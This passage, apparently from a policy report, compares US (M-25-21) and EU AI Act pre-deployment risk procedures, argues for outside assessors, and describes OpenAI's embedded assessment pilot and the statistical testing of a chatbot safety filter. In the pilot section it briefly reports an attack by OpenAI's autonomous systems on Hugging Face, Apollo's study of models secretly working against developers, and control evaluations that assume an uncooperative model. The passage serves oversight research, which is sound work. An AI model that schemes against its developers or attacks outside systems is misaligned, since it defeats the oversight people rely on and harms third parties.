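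Under M-25-21, AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight, so putting a person in charge of the final decision does not remove a use from the class. For example, the benefits tool's flag determined the outcome for the 800 claimants a year whose payments stay wrongly stopped after a person reviews them.

Human review can still matter indirectly, by affecting whether an AI's output is a principal basis for a decision. According to a footnote in the memorandum, AI can be part of a process in one of the fifteen categories without its output being a principal basis for the decision. Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), developed this point in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026). In OPM's view, an official who independently reviews the data, evaluates the reasoning and then adopts the AI's work has supplied a separate justification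 for the decision, so the AI's output is generally not a principal basis for it.

Kupor applied this test to common hiring tools. An AI tool that screens résumés is typically not high-impact if the official reads the underlying application, would reach the same result from it and records reasons that refer to it. The same tool is high-impact if officials in practice approve its output without checking the record, regardless of the written procedure. A tool that scores candidates is likely to be high-impact if the certifying official cannot trace how it produced a score. OPM formed these opinions about hiring in consultation with OMB, but each agency must still make its own determination.

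Adam Starr, OPM's chief information officer, argued that agencies had been too cautious in treating any use of AI in hiring as high-impact. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, welcomed the clearer instructions in FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), but objected that agencies may not have to apply any of the required safeguards to an AI summary or recommendation. Anex-Ries said such output will probably strongly influence who gets the job.

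Kupor's test is a reasonable reading of "principal basis", but like the Australian pilot, it lets an untested review exempt a use from compulsory testing. OPM offers some protection. It says agencies that use AI to screen applications should check the AI's accuracy by sampling, and its model wording commits them to revisit a determination if tests or audits show that the review is not working as described. By the same reasoning, the benefits tool would be high-impact, because a caseworker who had really worked from the claim file would probably have released many of those 800 payments.

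### What a federal agency must do first

Agencies must apply seven minimum practices to high-impact AI. Only the first two are stages that an agency completes before deployment.

| Practice | What the agency must do | When |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment testing | Test the AI and prepare plans to reduce its risks | Before deployment |
| AI impact assessment | Document seven elements | Before deployment, with later updates |
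| Monitoring | Look for harm, changes in the system and changes in how staff use it | During use |
| Training | Train and assess the staff who operate the AI | Periodically |
| Human oversight | Provide suitable oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe | During use |
| Appeals | Offer timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate | During use |
| Feedback | Let users and the public comment, where appropriate | During design, development and use |

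The other five practices cover how to run the system, but the agency has to prepare for most of them before deployment. If the welfare agency stopped its first payment in May and opened its appeals process in June, it would be out of compliance for a month.

The tests and plans must reflect the results the agency expects in the real world. Many agencies buy AI without seeing the code, model or data behind it, but M-25-21 still requires them to test it. They can query the service and observe the outputs, or give evaluation data to the vendor, which then tests its own product and reports the results. The memorandum sets no pass mark and does not require an independent tester.

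The impact assessment must cover at least these seven elements:

1. The purpose of the AI and its expected benefit compared with the existing process, with metrics or qualitative analysis to support the claim.
2. The quality of the data and the capability of the model, including what the data contain about groups that anti-discrimination law protects.
3. The possible effects on the public's privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, both of using the AI and of not using it, along with planned measures against any harm.
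4. A schedule for reassessment, and procedures for reassessing after a significant modification.
5. The costs and any expected savings.
6. The results of an independent review.
7. The signature of the person who accepts the risk.

The third element requires the agency to consider the harm in leaving things as they are. For the benefits tool, that harm includes the false claims the agency would keep paying if it rejected the proposal.

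The sixth element requires a review by someone who works at the agency but did not take part in developing the AI. The reviewer looks for concerns and gaps in the impact assessment. The agency must put any comments in the file and share them with the official who will accept the risk, so the review should come before the official signs. The agency does not have to resolve the comments. For example, a reviewer at the welfare agency could write that nobody has measured how many errors the caseworkers catch, and the official could still sign after reading this.

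M-25-21 directs agencies to let trained officials accept risk at "the lowest appropriate level", and encourages agencies to choose an official who is accountable for what the programme achieves. That person will know the work well and can decide quickly. At the welfare agency, this official might be the head of the fraud programme, who would accept a risk to claimants while answering to superiors for the money saved.

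M-25-21 has no separate stage for a detailed risk assessment. Agencies plan how to reduce risk partly during testing and partly in the impact assessment, but they do not have to rate the likelihood and severity of each failure or estimate the residual risk. The official might therefore sign without seeing either the assumed figure of 200 wrongful stops or the measured figure of 800. M-25-21 explicitly requires a risk assessment specific to the system only when an agency wants permission to skip one of the practices.

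### Waivers, shutdowns and the security approval

That permission is a waiver, and only the Chief AI Officer can grant one, in coordination with other relevant officials. The officer must find in writing, based on the risk assessment, that meeting a requirement would either increase the overall risk to safety or rights or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical agency operations. For example, a disaster agency might argue that finishing an impact assessment during a flood would delay a tool that sorts emergency calls, and that people could die in the meantime. An agency could not get a waiver merely because the assessment was slow or expensive.

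An agency's Chief AI Officer can waive one or more requirements for a single AI application or component. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, with the justification and evidence, and certify every year that it is still valid. The agency must publish a summary. However, the waiver does not need OMB's approval, and the officer who grants it is also responsible for promoting AI use across the agency.

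Kupor advises agencies to record waivers and determinations that a use is not high-impact in separate documents. After a determination, none of the seven practices applies, whereas a waiver removes only the requirements it names and leaves the use classified as high-impact. OPM's sample waiver has a space for compensating controls, such as audit logs or human certification of results.

If a high-impact use does not comply with the minimum practices, the agency must safely discontinue the AI function. Agencies must have a plan for suspending AI that performs badly, and they must stop using it altogether if they cannot properly reduce the risk. Small pilots that the Chief AI Officer has certified are exempt from the minimum practices.

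None of this replaces the authorisation to operate, a much older federal approval in which a senior official accepts the security and privacy risks of an information system. M-25-21 keeps the two processes separate. The security official might be satisfied that outsiders cannot break into the benefits tool and steal claimants' records, but would have no reason to ask how often the tool stops a valid payment. A signed authorisation is therefore not evidence that anyone accepted the risk of stopping valid payments.

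### The European Union divides the work between provider and deployer

The EU's AI Act covers private companies as well as public bodies, and it divides the duties between providers and deployers. The provider develops an AI system, or commissions one, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system in its work. If a European welfare agency bought the benefits tool, the vendor would be the provider and the agency would be the deployer. An agency that built the tool for its own caseworkers would be both.

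| Step | Who does it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Classification (Article 6) | Provider | Before release |
| Risk management (Article 9) | Provider | Throughout the system's life, with testing before release |
| Conformity assessment (Article 43) | Provider, sometimes with an outside body | Before release |
| Data protection impact assessment (GDPR, Article 35) | Whoever decides why and how to process the personal data, usually the deployer | Before the processing starts |
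| Fundamental rights impact assessment (Article 27) | Public bodies and some private deployers | Before first use |

A system can enter the high-risk class in two ways. The first is through product law, which applies if the AI is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as medical devices, or is itself such a product, and if the law requires an outside body to assess that product. The second is through Annex III of the Act, which lists uses in eight areas. The National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples. Annex III also covers AI that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce or revoke them, so it almost certainly covers the benefits tool.

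A provider can decide for itself that a system in one of these areas is not high-risk. Article 6(3) allows this where the system poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, which includes not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. The system must also do at least one of these things:

- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed
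- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- do preparatory work for an assessment

The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. Profiling means using personal data to automatically evaluate someone's characteristics, such as their finances, reliability or behaviour. The benefits tool profiles each claimant whose file it reads, so its provider could not use the exemption, even if the provider called the flag preparatory work and a caseworker made every decision. This rule is firmer than the American one because it depends on what the system does with the data, so nobody has to judge how carefully caseworkers review its output.

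Article 6(4) requires a provider that uses the exemption to document its reasoning before release. The provider must also register the system in a public EU database. It does not need approval, but national authorities can request the document. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, shortened the public entry. The provider must still identify which of the four conditions it relies on, but no longer has to publish a summary of its grounds. The US rules are more open on this point, because a federal agency must publish its justification for taking a use that is presumed high-impact out of that class.

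To help make these judgements more consistent, the European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) in May 2026, with practical examples. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act, according to the Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026). The Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high risk guidelines*.

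### What the provider must finish before release

Article 9 requires something close to a detailed risk assessment. The provider must identify known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and evaluate them under intended use and foreseeable misuse. It must first remove or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible. It must then add controls for the risks it cannot remove, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. After these steps, the provider must be able to judge the residual risk acceptable, both for each hazard and for the system as a whole.

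The provider must also test the system before release, against metrics and thresholds it set in advance. A vendor could not run the benefits tool on past claims, find that it wrongly flags 2% of them and only then decide that 2% is acceptable, but it could choose a lenient threshold at the start. M-25-21 has no equivalent requirement.

The conformity assessment checks whether the system meets the Act's requirements, including those on risk management, data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. For seven of the eight areas in Annex III, including benefits, the provider does this check itself. It examines its quality management system and technical documentation, and confirms that its design process matches that documentation. For the eighth area, biometrics (such as identifying people by their faces), the provider can do the check itself only if it has applied harmonised standards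 or official specifications. Otherwise it needs a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated for this work.

Harmonised standards are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A provider that follows them is legally presumed to meet the requirements they cover, so their drafters have a large influence on what the Act demands in practice. The European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, pressed the Commission to be more open about the drafting, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

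AI in regulated products goes through the product's existing assessment, with the AI Act's requirements added. The 2026 amendments clarified that a manufacturer does not need an outside assessor just because its product contains AI. If the product's rules let the manufacturer assess the product itself by following harmonised standards, it can still do so, provided it also applies standards or specifications covering all the AI requirements. The amendments also reduced how much of the AI in these products counts as high-risk, because AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or performance is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

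After the conformity assessment, the provider signs a declaration of conformity, attaches the CE mark and, for most Annex III systems, registers the system in the EU database. By signing, the provider declares that the system meets the legal requirements, whereas the official who signs a US impact assessment accepts the risk of one particular use.

### What the deployer must finish before use

The deployer's main task is the fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27. The duty covers public bodies and private organisations that provide public services, for all Annex III uses except critical infrastructure. It also covers any deployer that uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. Other private deployers are exempt, so a retailer that uses AI to choose between job applicants has a high-risk system but does not need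 this assessment.

The assessment must describe:

- the work in which the deployer will use the system
- how long and how often the deployer will use it
- the groups of people it is likely to affect, and the specific harms they could suffer
- how human oversight will work
- what the deployer will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain

The deployer relies on the provider's instructions for much of this assessment, so the provider's work has to come first. Article 27 applies to the first use of a system. In similar cases, the deployer can reuse an earlier assessment, including one by the provider, but must update it if the facts change.

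The deployer must then send the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. The deployer does not need the authority's approval or have to wait for a reply. For example, a welfare agency could report that claimants with irregular earnings are likely to lose payments, describe its complaints process and start using the tool.

Article 27 does not prescribe how to rate the harms. One option is a method that the Commission has published for EU-funded AI researchers. According to Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, the assessor rates the harm to each right separately, using four levels of likelihood and four of severity. The method does not use numerical scores or average across rights, so, as in Australia, a low rating cannot offset a high one. The Act also requires the Commission's AI Office to produce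 a questionnaire template for deployers, which may determine the format most of them use.

The deployer may also need a data protection impact assessment under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The GDPR requires one before any processing of personal data that is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. The cases it lists include systematic and extensive profiling that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, which describes the benefits tool well. The assessment must cover the processing and its purpose, whether it is necessary and proportionate, the risks to the people concerned, and the measures planned to address them.

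This assessment may have to come before all the others. If the welfare agency trains the tool on past claims, it processes claimants' personal data long before any caseworker sees a flag, so it may need to assess that processing before development starts. Under the GDPR, an organisation that cannot reduce a high risk to an acceptable level must consult the data protection authority before it starts the processing. The authority normally has eight weeks to respond and can prohibit the processing.

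The two impact assessments overlap, and the 2026 amendments let a deployer copy relevant parts of its data protection assessment into its fundamental rights assessment, or refer to them there. The fundamental rights assessment is still needed because a wrongly stopped payment raises questions about social assistance and a fair appeal that privacy specialists could easily miss.

### What applies in December 2026

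Most of these EU steps are not yet compulsory. The duties for high-risk systems in Annex III were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the amending regulation, which came into force on 27 July, moved them to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI in regulated products now start on 2 August 2028. The main reasons the European Union gave for the delay were that the technical standards and the national authorities that would oversee the rules were not ready on time.

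| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first bans on certain AI practices |
| 2 August 2026 | The Act's general start date, including most transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI that makes sexual images without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III systems, including Articles 6, 9 and 27 |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |
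| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

In December 2026, a European welfare agency could deploy the benefits tool without a fundamental rights impact assessment, and the vendor could sell it without the risk management that Article 9 describes. The agency must still complete a data protection impact assessment, the only document in this sequence required now, because the GDPR already applies in full. The amendments did not postpone the Act's articles on conformity assessment and registration. Those articles probably have no practical effect yet, because they apply to high-risk systems, and the article that defines those systems does not apply until December 2027.

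If a system reaches the market before the new dates, the high-risk duties will apply to it only after a significant change in its design. A system counts as on the market once the provider has released the first unit of that type and model. A company could therefore release a recruitment tool in November 2027 and go on selling the same design to new customers for years without a conformity assessment. However, providers and deployers of tools intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design never changes. If the welfare agency launched its tool just before the 2027 deadline, the agency could use it for more than two and a half years before the high-risk duties applied.

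### What neither regime clearly requires

Neither regime clearly requires an independent party to test each control. In the United States, the independent reviewer studies the written impact assessment. The agency itself must test the AI in a way that reflects real-world results, and a careful agency would include its caseworkers in that test. But M-25-21 does not plainly stop a less careful agency from running the tool on past claims, reporting its error rate and treating the caseworkers' review as a planned measure.

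EU rules could leave the caseworkers' oversight of the tool untested. The provider must design the tool so that people can oversee it, but it has no access to the agency's caseworkers and cannot know that they will have ninety seconds per claim. The agency knows this, but Article 27 requires it only to describe how oversight will work. Both could meet these requirements without anyone planting a valid claim among the flagged files to see whether a caseworker notices it.

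The new EU ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent comes closer to requiring that controls work. It applies to systems built for that purpose and to general image generators that can foreseeably produce such images. A provider may release a general generator only if the generator has reasonable and adequate safeguards that reliably prevent such images. According to the EU's explanation of the rule, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood. The provider can still do the testing itself.

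Both regimes also leave open how much residual risk is acceptable. In the EU, the provider sets its own thresholds and judges its own residual risk. In the United States, the signing official can accept any level of risk that the agency's policies and other laws allow.

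## The case for having outsiders judge risk and impact

In most of the procedures described so far, the organisation proposing an AI system also rates the system's risk and describes its effects. The welfare agency fills in its own screening form, an EU provider decides whether its own product is high-risk, and even the independent reviewer under M-25-21 works for the agency. Some researchers and campaign groups think this gives the proposing organisation too much power. They generally accept that an organisation should assess its own system, since it knows the system best, but they want outsiders to be able to check the assessment, add to it and, in some versions, overrule it.

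### The proposer gains from a low rating

Suppose the EU's high-risk duties would cost a vendor €200,000 and delay its product by three months. The vendor avoids both if it decides that the product is exempt, but if that decision is wrong, most of the harm falls on the people the product evaluates. Even an honest vendor may lean towards exemption, because a phrase such as "significant risk" leaves room for judgement and nobody involved in the decision represents those people.

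In September 2023, while EU legislators were still negotiating the AI Act, 118 civil society organisations objected in a joint statement to letting developers decide whether the law covered them (BEUC, *EU legislators must close dangerous loophole in AI Act*, 2023). The Commission's original draft treated a system as high-risk if its purpose appeared on the list in Annex III, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Statement with 118 organizations*. Parliament and the Council then added an exemption that developers could apply to themselves. Access Now, in *EU legislators must close dangerous loophole in AI Act*, also predicted that national authorities would lack the resources to check developers' decisions to use the exemption.

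The exemption survived as Article 6(3), although it has conditions and never covers profiling. The Commission then proposed to drop the duty to register exempted systems, which shifted the argument to whether the public would know who had used the exemption. European Disability Forum's open letter *A call to EU legislators* replied that careless providers could then undercut responsible ones, and that people could not challenge an exemption they did not know about. Parliament and the Council both restored registration, but Amnesty International's *Safeguard the AI Act* complains that their versions left out the reason for the exemption. The final amendments still leave the provider's detailed grounds out of the public database.

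The signatories of these letters could not show how often providers would misuse the exemption, because the high-risk duties had not started, so they argued from incentives. Those incentives are a good reason to want a check on the provider's decision, but they do not show that most providers would decide wrongly.

### Affected people know things the proposer does not

An agency can miss a harm even when it has no reason to cheat. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018), a proposal from the AI Now Institute, gives the example of a highway in Corpus Christi, Texas. The environmental assessment did not anticipate that the road would further segregate a historically Black neighbourhood, and the residents later won a settlement worth millions of dollars. They could have described the problem before construction started if somebody had asked them and taken the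 answer seriously.

Claimants could do the same for the benefits tool. A warehouse worker knows that overtime before Christmas makes December's pay look suspicious. Someone on night shifts knows that the agency's telephone line is open only while they sleep. The agency could find out both facts, but the tool's designers have no particular reason to look for them.

Some harms also occur when a system works as intended. *Assembling Accountability* (2021), a study of impact assessments in other fields by the US research institute Data & Society, uses face recognition as an example. An inaccurate system can lead to a wrongful arrest, but even an accurate system can discourage people from attending a protest. The benefits tool could have a similar effect if people with valid claims stopped applying for fear of being accused of fraud. The agency's error rate would not show this because it covers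 only submitted claims.

### An unpublished assessment is hard to challenge

In 2012 the data analysis company Palantir gave its software to the New Orleans police free of charge, so the city council was less likely to notice it. Journalists revealed in February 2018 that the police had been using it to predict crime, and within weeks the mayor's office let the agreement expire. Reisman and colleagues argue that an assessment before deployment would have brought out the objections earlier and perhaps led the city to reject the system.

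People can request government records, but they need to know what to ask for. Students at the University of Maryland asked all fifty US states about software that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending. The answers varied so much that the students could hardly compare them, and the students sometimes had to explain to officials what such software was.

Data & Society uses the scholar Mark Bovens's definition of accountability, in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. By this definition, a company that audits itself and voluntarily publishes the result is not yet accountable, because it is both the actor and the forum.

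### AI Now's proposal

Reisman and colleagues designed a procedure for public agencies that starts before an agency commits itself to a system:

1. The agency publishes its definition of an automated decision system.
2. It discloses each system it uses or plans to use, with its purpose, reach and timetable.
3. It assesses the system itself, including possible errors, bias and harm to particular communities.
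4. It publishes a plan for giving outside researchers access.
5. The public comments.
6. If the agency does not deal with the problems, people can take a challenge to an oversight body or a court, which could stop the agency from using the system.

The agency would repeat the process regularly, for example every two years. The agency would still write the main assessment, but other people could see, correct and contest it.

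The timing of the researchers' access is a weakness. They would normally get it after deployment, for example within six months, although people could use the comment period to ask for an earlier review. If researchers did not test the caseworkers' review of the benefits tool's flags until six months after deployment, about 400 claimants would already have wrongly lost a payment.

Outsiders may also ask whether to use AI at all, a question the project team has little reason to raise. Nicole Ozer and Brady Hirsch make this question central to the Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026). They argue that too many US state leaders accept claims about AI's benefits and go straight to how to introduce it. The welfare agency might prevent more overpayments by simplifying a confusing form than by flagging the people who filled it in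 wrongly. M-25-21 requires a comparison with the existing process, but the team that wants the AI can make that comparison and does not have to consider a better form.

### Four ways to involve outsiders

| Remedy | What outsiders gain | What they may still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | Knowledge of the system and the proposer's reasons | Time and expertise to use it |
| Consultation | A chance to add facts and objections | Any power to make the proposer respond |
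| Independent review | A closer look at the system or the records | Full access, and a say in the decision |
| A regulator's decision | Somebody who can refuse permission or set conditions | Enough staff, and knowledge of local circumstances |

Of the remedies, publishing an assessment most helps people who want to challenge it, and it makes the others work better. But publication helps little if the assessment is 200 pages of technical and legal language, so Reisman and colleagues want a detailed version for experts and a plain summary for everyone else.

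Consultation is the best way to learn what claimants know. Data & Society warns that officials can end up holding a meeting only because they must and then changing nothing. Consultation can also take hours of unpaid work from people with little time to spare. The welfare agency could reduce both problems by paying claimants to take part and publishing a reply to each main objection.

Independent review and a regulator's decision both address the proposer's incentive to choose a low rating, but two cases in *Assembling Accountability* show how much they differ. In 2014 Anadarko Petroleum, which wanted to drill dozens of gas wells on federal land in Wyoming, hired a consultancy to study the environmental effects. The Bureau of Land Management, a federal agency, published the study, let anyone comment and then decided on the permit. In 2018 Facebook hired a different consultancy to study its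 effects on human rights in Myanmar, where violence had driven over half a million Rohingya into Bangladesh. The consultants interviewed about 60 people, and Facebook published their report, but it never used the word "refugee". Facebook alone decided what to do about the recommendations.

Both companies hired their own assessors, but only Anadarko needed a regulator's permission. A regulator who can refuse a permit can also reject a poor study, so the company has a reason to pay for a good one. If the study is public, opponents can also contest it in court. These lawsuits have gradually clarified what a US environmental assessment must contain.

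### OpenAI's embedded assessors

The developers of the most capable models have recently started letting outsiders work inside their offices. Until then, outside evaluators had mostly tested models remotely before release, according to GovAI's September 2026 paper *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. Such tests cannot show how a developer uses and supervises a model internally. The paper recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear way to escalate concerns.

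That same month OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to its internal systems. Details had recently emerged of an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. On 16 November OpenAI named its first four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes OpenAI's description of their tasks in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Two of the assessors gave more detail, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

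| Assessor | What it will study | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run to date that uses rewards (reinforcement learning) | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | The scope and quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests | Six weeks from early December |
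| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some publication |

Transluce published the most complete terms for its work with OpenAI. Its staff can use a few models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and can read the models' unedited reasoning. They can also study selected tests, many past transcripts and OpenAI's safety case documents. They accept no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. OpenAI must approve each person in advance and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

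OpenAI can ask for redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information before Transluce publishes. Transluce cannot publish results about models OpenAI keeps for internal use. Its complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear complaints about access.

Apollo Research has similar limits on what it can publish. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not a finding that is merely unfavourable. Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee tells it in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can tell readers that.

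Several safety researchers thought this fell well short of Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. She argued that staff help an assessor notice what it has missed. If an employee whom OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI fired in October, called the September promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly.

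OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Transluce wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's, and it expects to carry out a broader assessment in early 2027. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that Nightingale researchers thought the limits could leave Apollo unable to reach a definitive finding.

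The programme still improves on testing from a distance, because an outsider who can read past transcripts and a model's unedited reasoning can find failures that the company's own tests missed. But it is independent review with partial publication, and OpenAI still makes the decision. The closest thing to a forum is the committee that receives Transluce's full findings, and it belongs to the OpenAI Foundation. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), written before the pilot began, acknowledges that such work "may not amount to much" if the findings have little influence on development decisions.

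### Cost, secrecy and scarce experts

Involving outsiders takes time, and delay can hurt people too. Suppose the benefits tool would save the agency £100,000 a month in false claims, so a one-month comment period costs that much. The unexpected wrongful stops cost claimants £360,000 a year, so the comment period is worthwhile in the first year alone if it has more than a 28% chance of leading the agency to prevent them. A chance that high seems plausible for this tool, but it would not be for a program that sorts the agency's post.

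Publication takes the least effort of the four remedies and suits the widest range of uses. It may also save work, because people who can read a list of systems send narrower requests for records. Consultation and outside review make more sense for proposals selected for full assessment at screening. Reisman and colleagues would exempt a spell-checker from the process and allow a brief update where nothing important has changed. An agency can also take comments while it is still choosing a vendor, which removes much of the delay.

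Confidentiality can justify withholding some details of a system, but not its existence, its purpose or the results of the agency's impact assessment. Fraudsters could evade detection if they knew exactly what triggers a flag, and a vendor may have spent years on its model. Reisman and colleagues advise that, before signing a contract, agencies have vendors waive secrecy over information about testing and unequal effects. Independent reviewers and regulators can read the rest in confidence.

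Redaction can still remove useful information. METR's *gpt-oss methodology review* (2025) describes a case where OpenAI asked METR to delete a reference to an unpublished draft. METR kept all its conclusions, but the reference had helped explain how OpenAI followed up on one of METR's recommendations, so readers lost some evidence of how the company responds to criticism.

Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that knows the questions can train its model to pass. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes methods that keep test material private, including one in which Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts. For a confidential biosecurity test, the secure computation took just over a minute. An assessor can use these methods to test a model's answers, but not to find out whether staff ignore alarms.

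The shortage of experts is harder to solve. A regulator without technical staff may approve whatever it receives or let a backlog build up. Reisman and colleagues also worry that outside auditing could become an "unfunded tax" on researchers and communities, who would do the government's checking without pay. They suggest setting money aside for auditors or funding a government-wide oversight body. Consultation depends less on these experts, because a claimant can explain how a stopped payment leads to missed rent without understanding machine learning.

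### Assessors who need the company's permission

An outside assessor may be less independent than it looks. If a company can decide whom to invite back, even an unpaid assessor has a reason to be lenient. Data & Society warns that formally independent assessors can come to depend on a good reputation with industry or with regulators friendly to it, and suggests other sources of funding or pooled resources. Separate funding would help an auditor whom the welfare agency would otherwise pay, but it would change little for Transluce, which works for OpenAI without a fee and still needs OpenAI's approval for its staff and its access.

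Publishing the terms and the refused requests lets readers judge how far to trust a finding. If Transluce reports that it asked for certain training records and OpenAI refused, readers can see that its report does not clear that training. But only someone with a legal right to see the missing records can obtain them despite a refusal, which is the best argument for giving a public body the power to inspect as well as to decide. An inspector general's office with its own budget could plant valid claims among the flagged files at the welfare agency without the permission of the head of the fraud programme.

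## The case for approving only on evidence that controls work

Advocates of control testing think an official should approve a system only after its important controls have worked in a test, because a completed form shows only that somebody has described them. For example, an inspector can plant valid claims among the flagged files and count how many the caseworkers recognise as valid, which nobody can learn by reading the agency's forms. Computer security, banking and the development of frontier models (the most capable AI models) all have procedures that rely on this kind of evidence.

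The person filling in a form usually has to state whether a control exists, and can truthfully say yes even when the control is useless. A fire door that staff prop open with a chair is still marked as a fire door on the building plan. The person filling in the form has often designed the control too, and may be less likely than others to notice its flaws.

Small errors also matter more in estimates of how well a strong control works than in most other entries on the form. If an official believes a control stops 99% of failures but it stops only 95%, then 5% get past it instead of 1%, so the residual risk is five times the official's estimate. The estimate of inherent risk would have to be too low by a factor of five to cause the same error.

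### From a claim to a measured risk

Suppose a pharmacy chain wants a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. Parents will ask it about children's doses about 10,000 times a year, and in trials it gets 5% of those answers dangerously wrong, which would mean 500 wrong doses a year. The chain's control is a filter that spots these questions and passes them to a pharmacist.

The evaluator starts by writing down what the control must do, in words that a test could prove false. For example, a single counterexample would disprove "The filter passes every question about a child's dose to a pharmacist before the chatbot answers, at any hour", whereas "The filter handles children's doses" is too vague to test.

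Next comes the acceptance criterion, which has to follow from the risk the official is willing to accept. Suppose that is ten wrong doses a year. If *m* is the share of questions the filter misses, then:

wrong doses per year = 10,000 × *m* × 0.05

The filter can therefore miss at most 2%. The evaluator plans to send it 500 test questions and pass it only if it misses four or fewer. Allowing ten misses, exactly 2%, would be too generous because a somewhat worse filter could easily pass by luck. With the limit at four, a filter that really missed 2% would pass only about 3% of the time. The evaluator also limits false alarms, since a filter that sent every question to a pharmacist would miss nothing but make the chatbot pointless. The evaluator needs to put both limits in writing before anyone sees a result.

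NIST's SP 800-53A, a widely used guide to assessing security and privacy controls, describes three methods. Assessors *examine* documents, settings and logs, *interview* the people who run the control or depend on it, and *test* the control by exercising it and comparing what happens with what should happen. NIST wrote the guide for information systems in general, but the methods suit the pharmacy's filter well.

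Examination and interviews are good ways to find design faults. The filter's settings show that it reads only the latest message. If a parent writes "my daughter is four" and two messages later asks how much ibuprofen to give, the filter does not detect that the question is about a child. In interviews, the pharmacists mention that they go home at eight. The chatbot answers any question that nobody picks up within ten minutes, so after eight it answers questions meant for the pharmacists. A test of five hundred questions sent on a Tuesday morning would not have revealed this.

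The evaluator then tests the filter in operation, using questions with spelling mistakes, questions with details spread over several messages and questions sent at night. The filter fails on 40 of the 500 questions, or 8%. At that rate, parents would get 40 wrong doses a year, four times as many as the official would accept.

The evaluator records each failure separately. Of these, 22 involve details from earlier messages, 11 happened at night and seven involve misspelled medicines. An average failure rate of 8% sounds like a slight general weakness, but the list shows three specific faults that the chain can fix. SP 800-53A has assessors mark each finding as "satisfied" or "other than satisfied", which makes it harder to hide a failure in an overall score.

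After the repairs, the evaluator needs 500 new questions, because the team has seen the old ones and could make the filter catch those without improving it much overall. This time the filter misses three, so it passes. The revised estimate is 10,000 × 0.006 × 0.05, or three wrong doses a year. Because of chance in the sample, the filter's true miss rate could be about 1.5%, which would mean about eight wrong doses a year. The 5% error rate may also be too low, because a question that confuses the filter may confuse the chatbot as well. The official can now base the decision on an estimate of three wrong doses a year, perhaps eight, and on a record of how the evaluator reached it.

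Researchers who work on frontier models also use "control evaluation" for testing safeguards on the assumption that the model itself is uncooperative.

### Independent validation in banks

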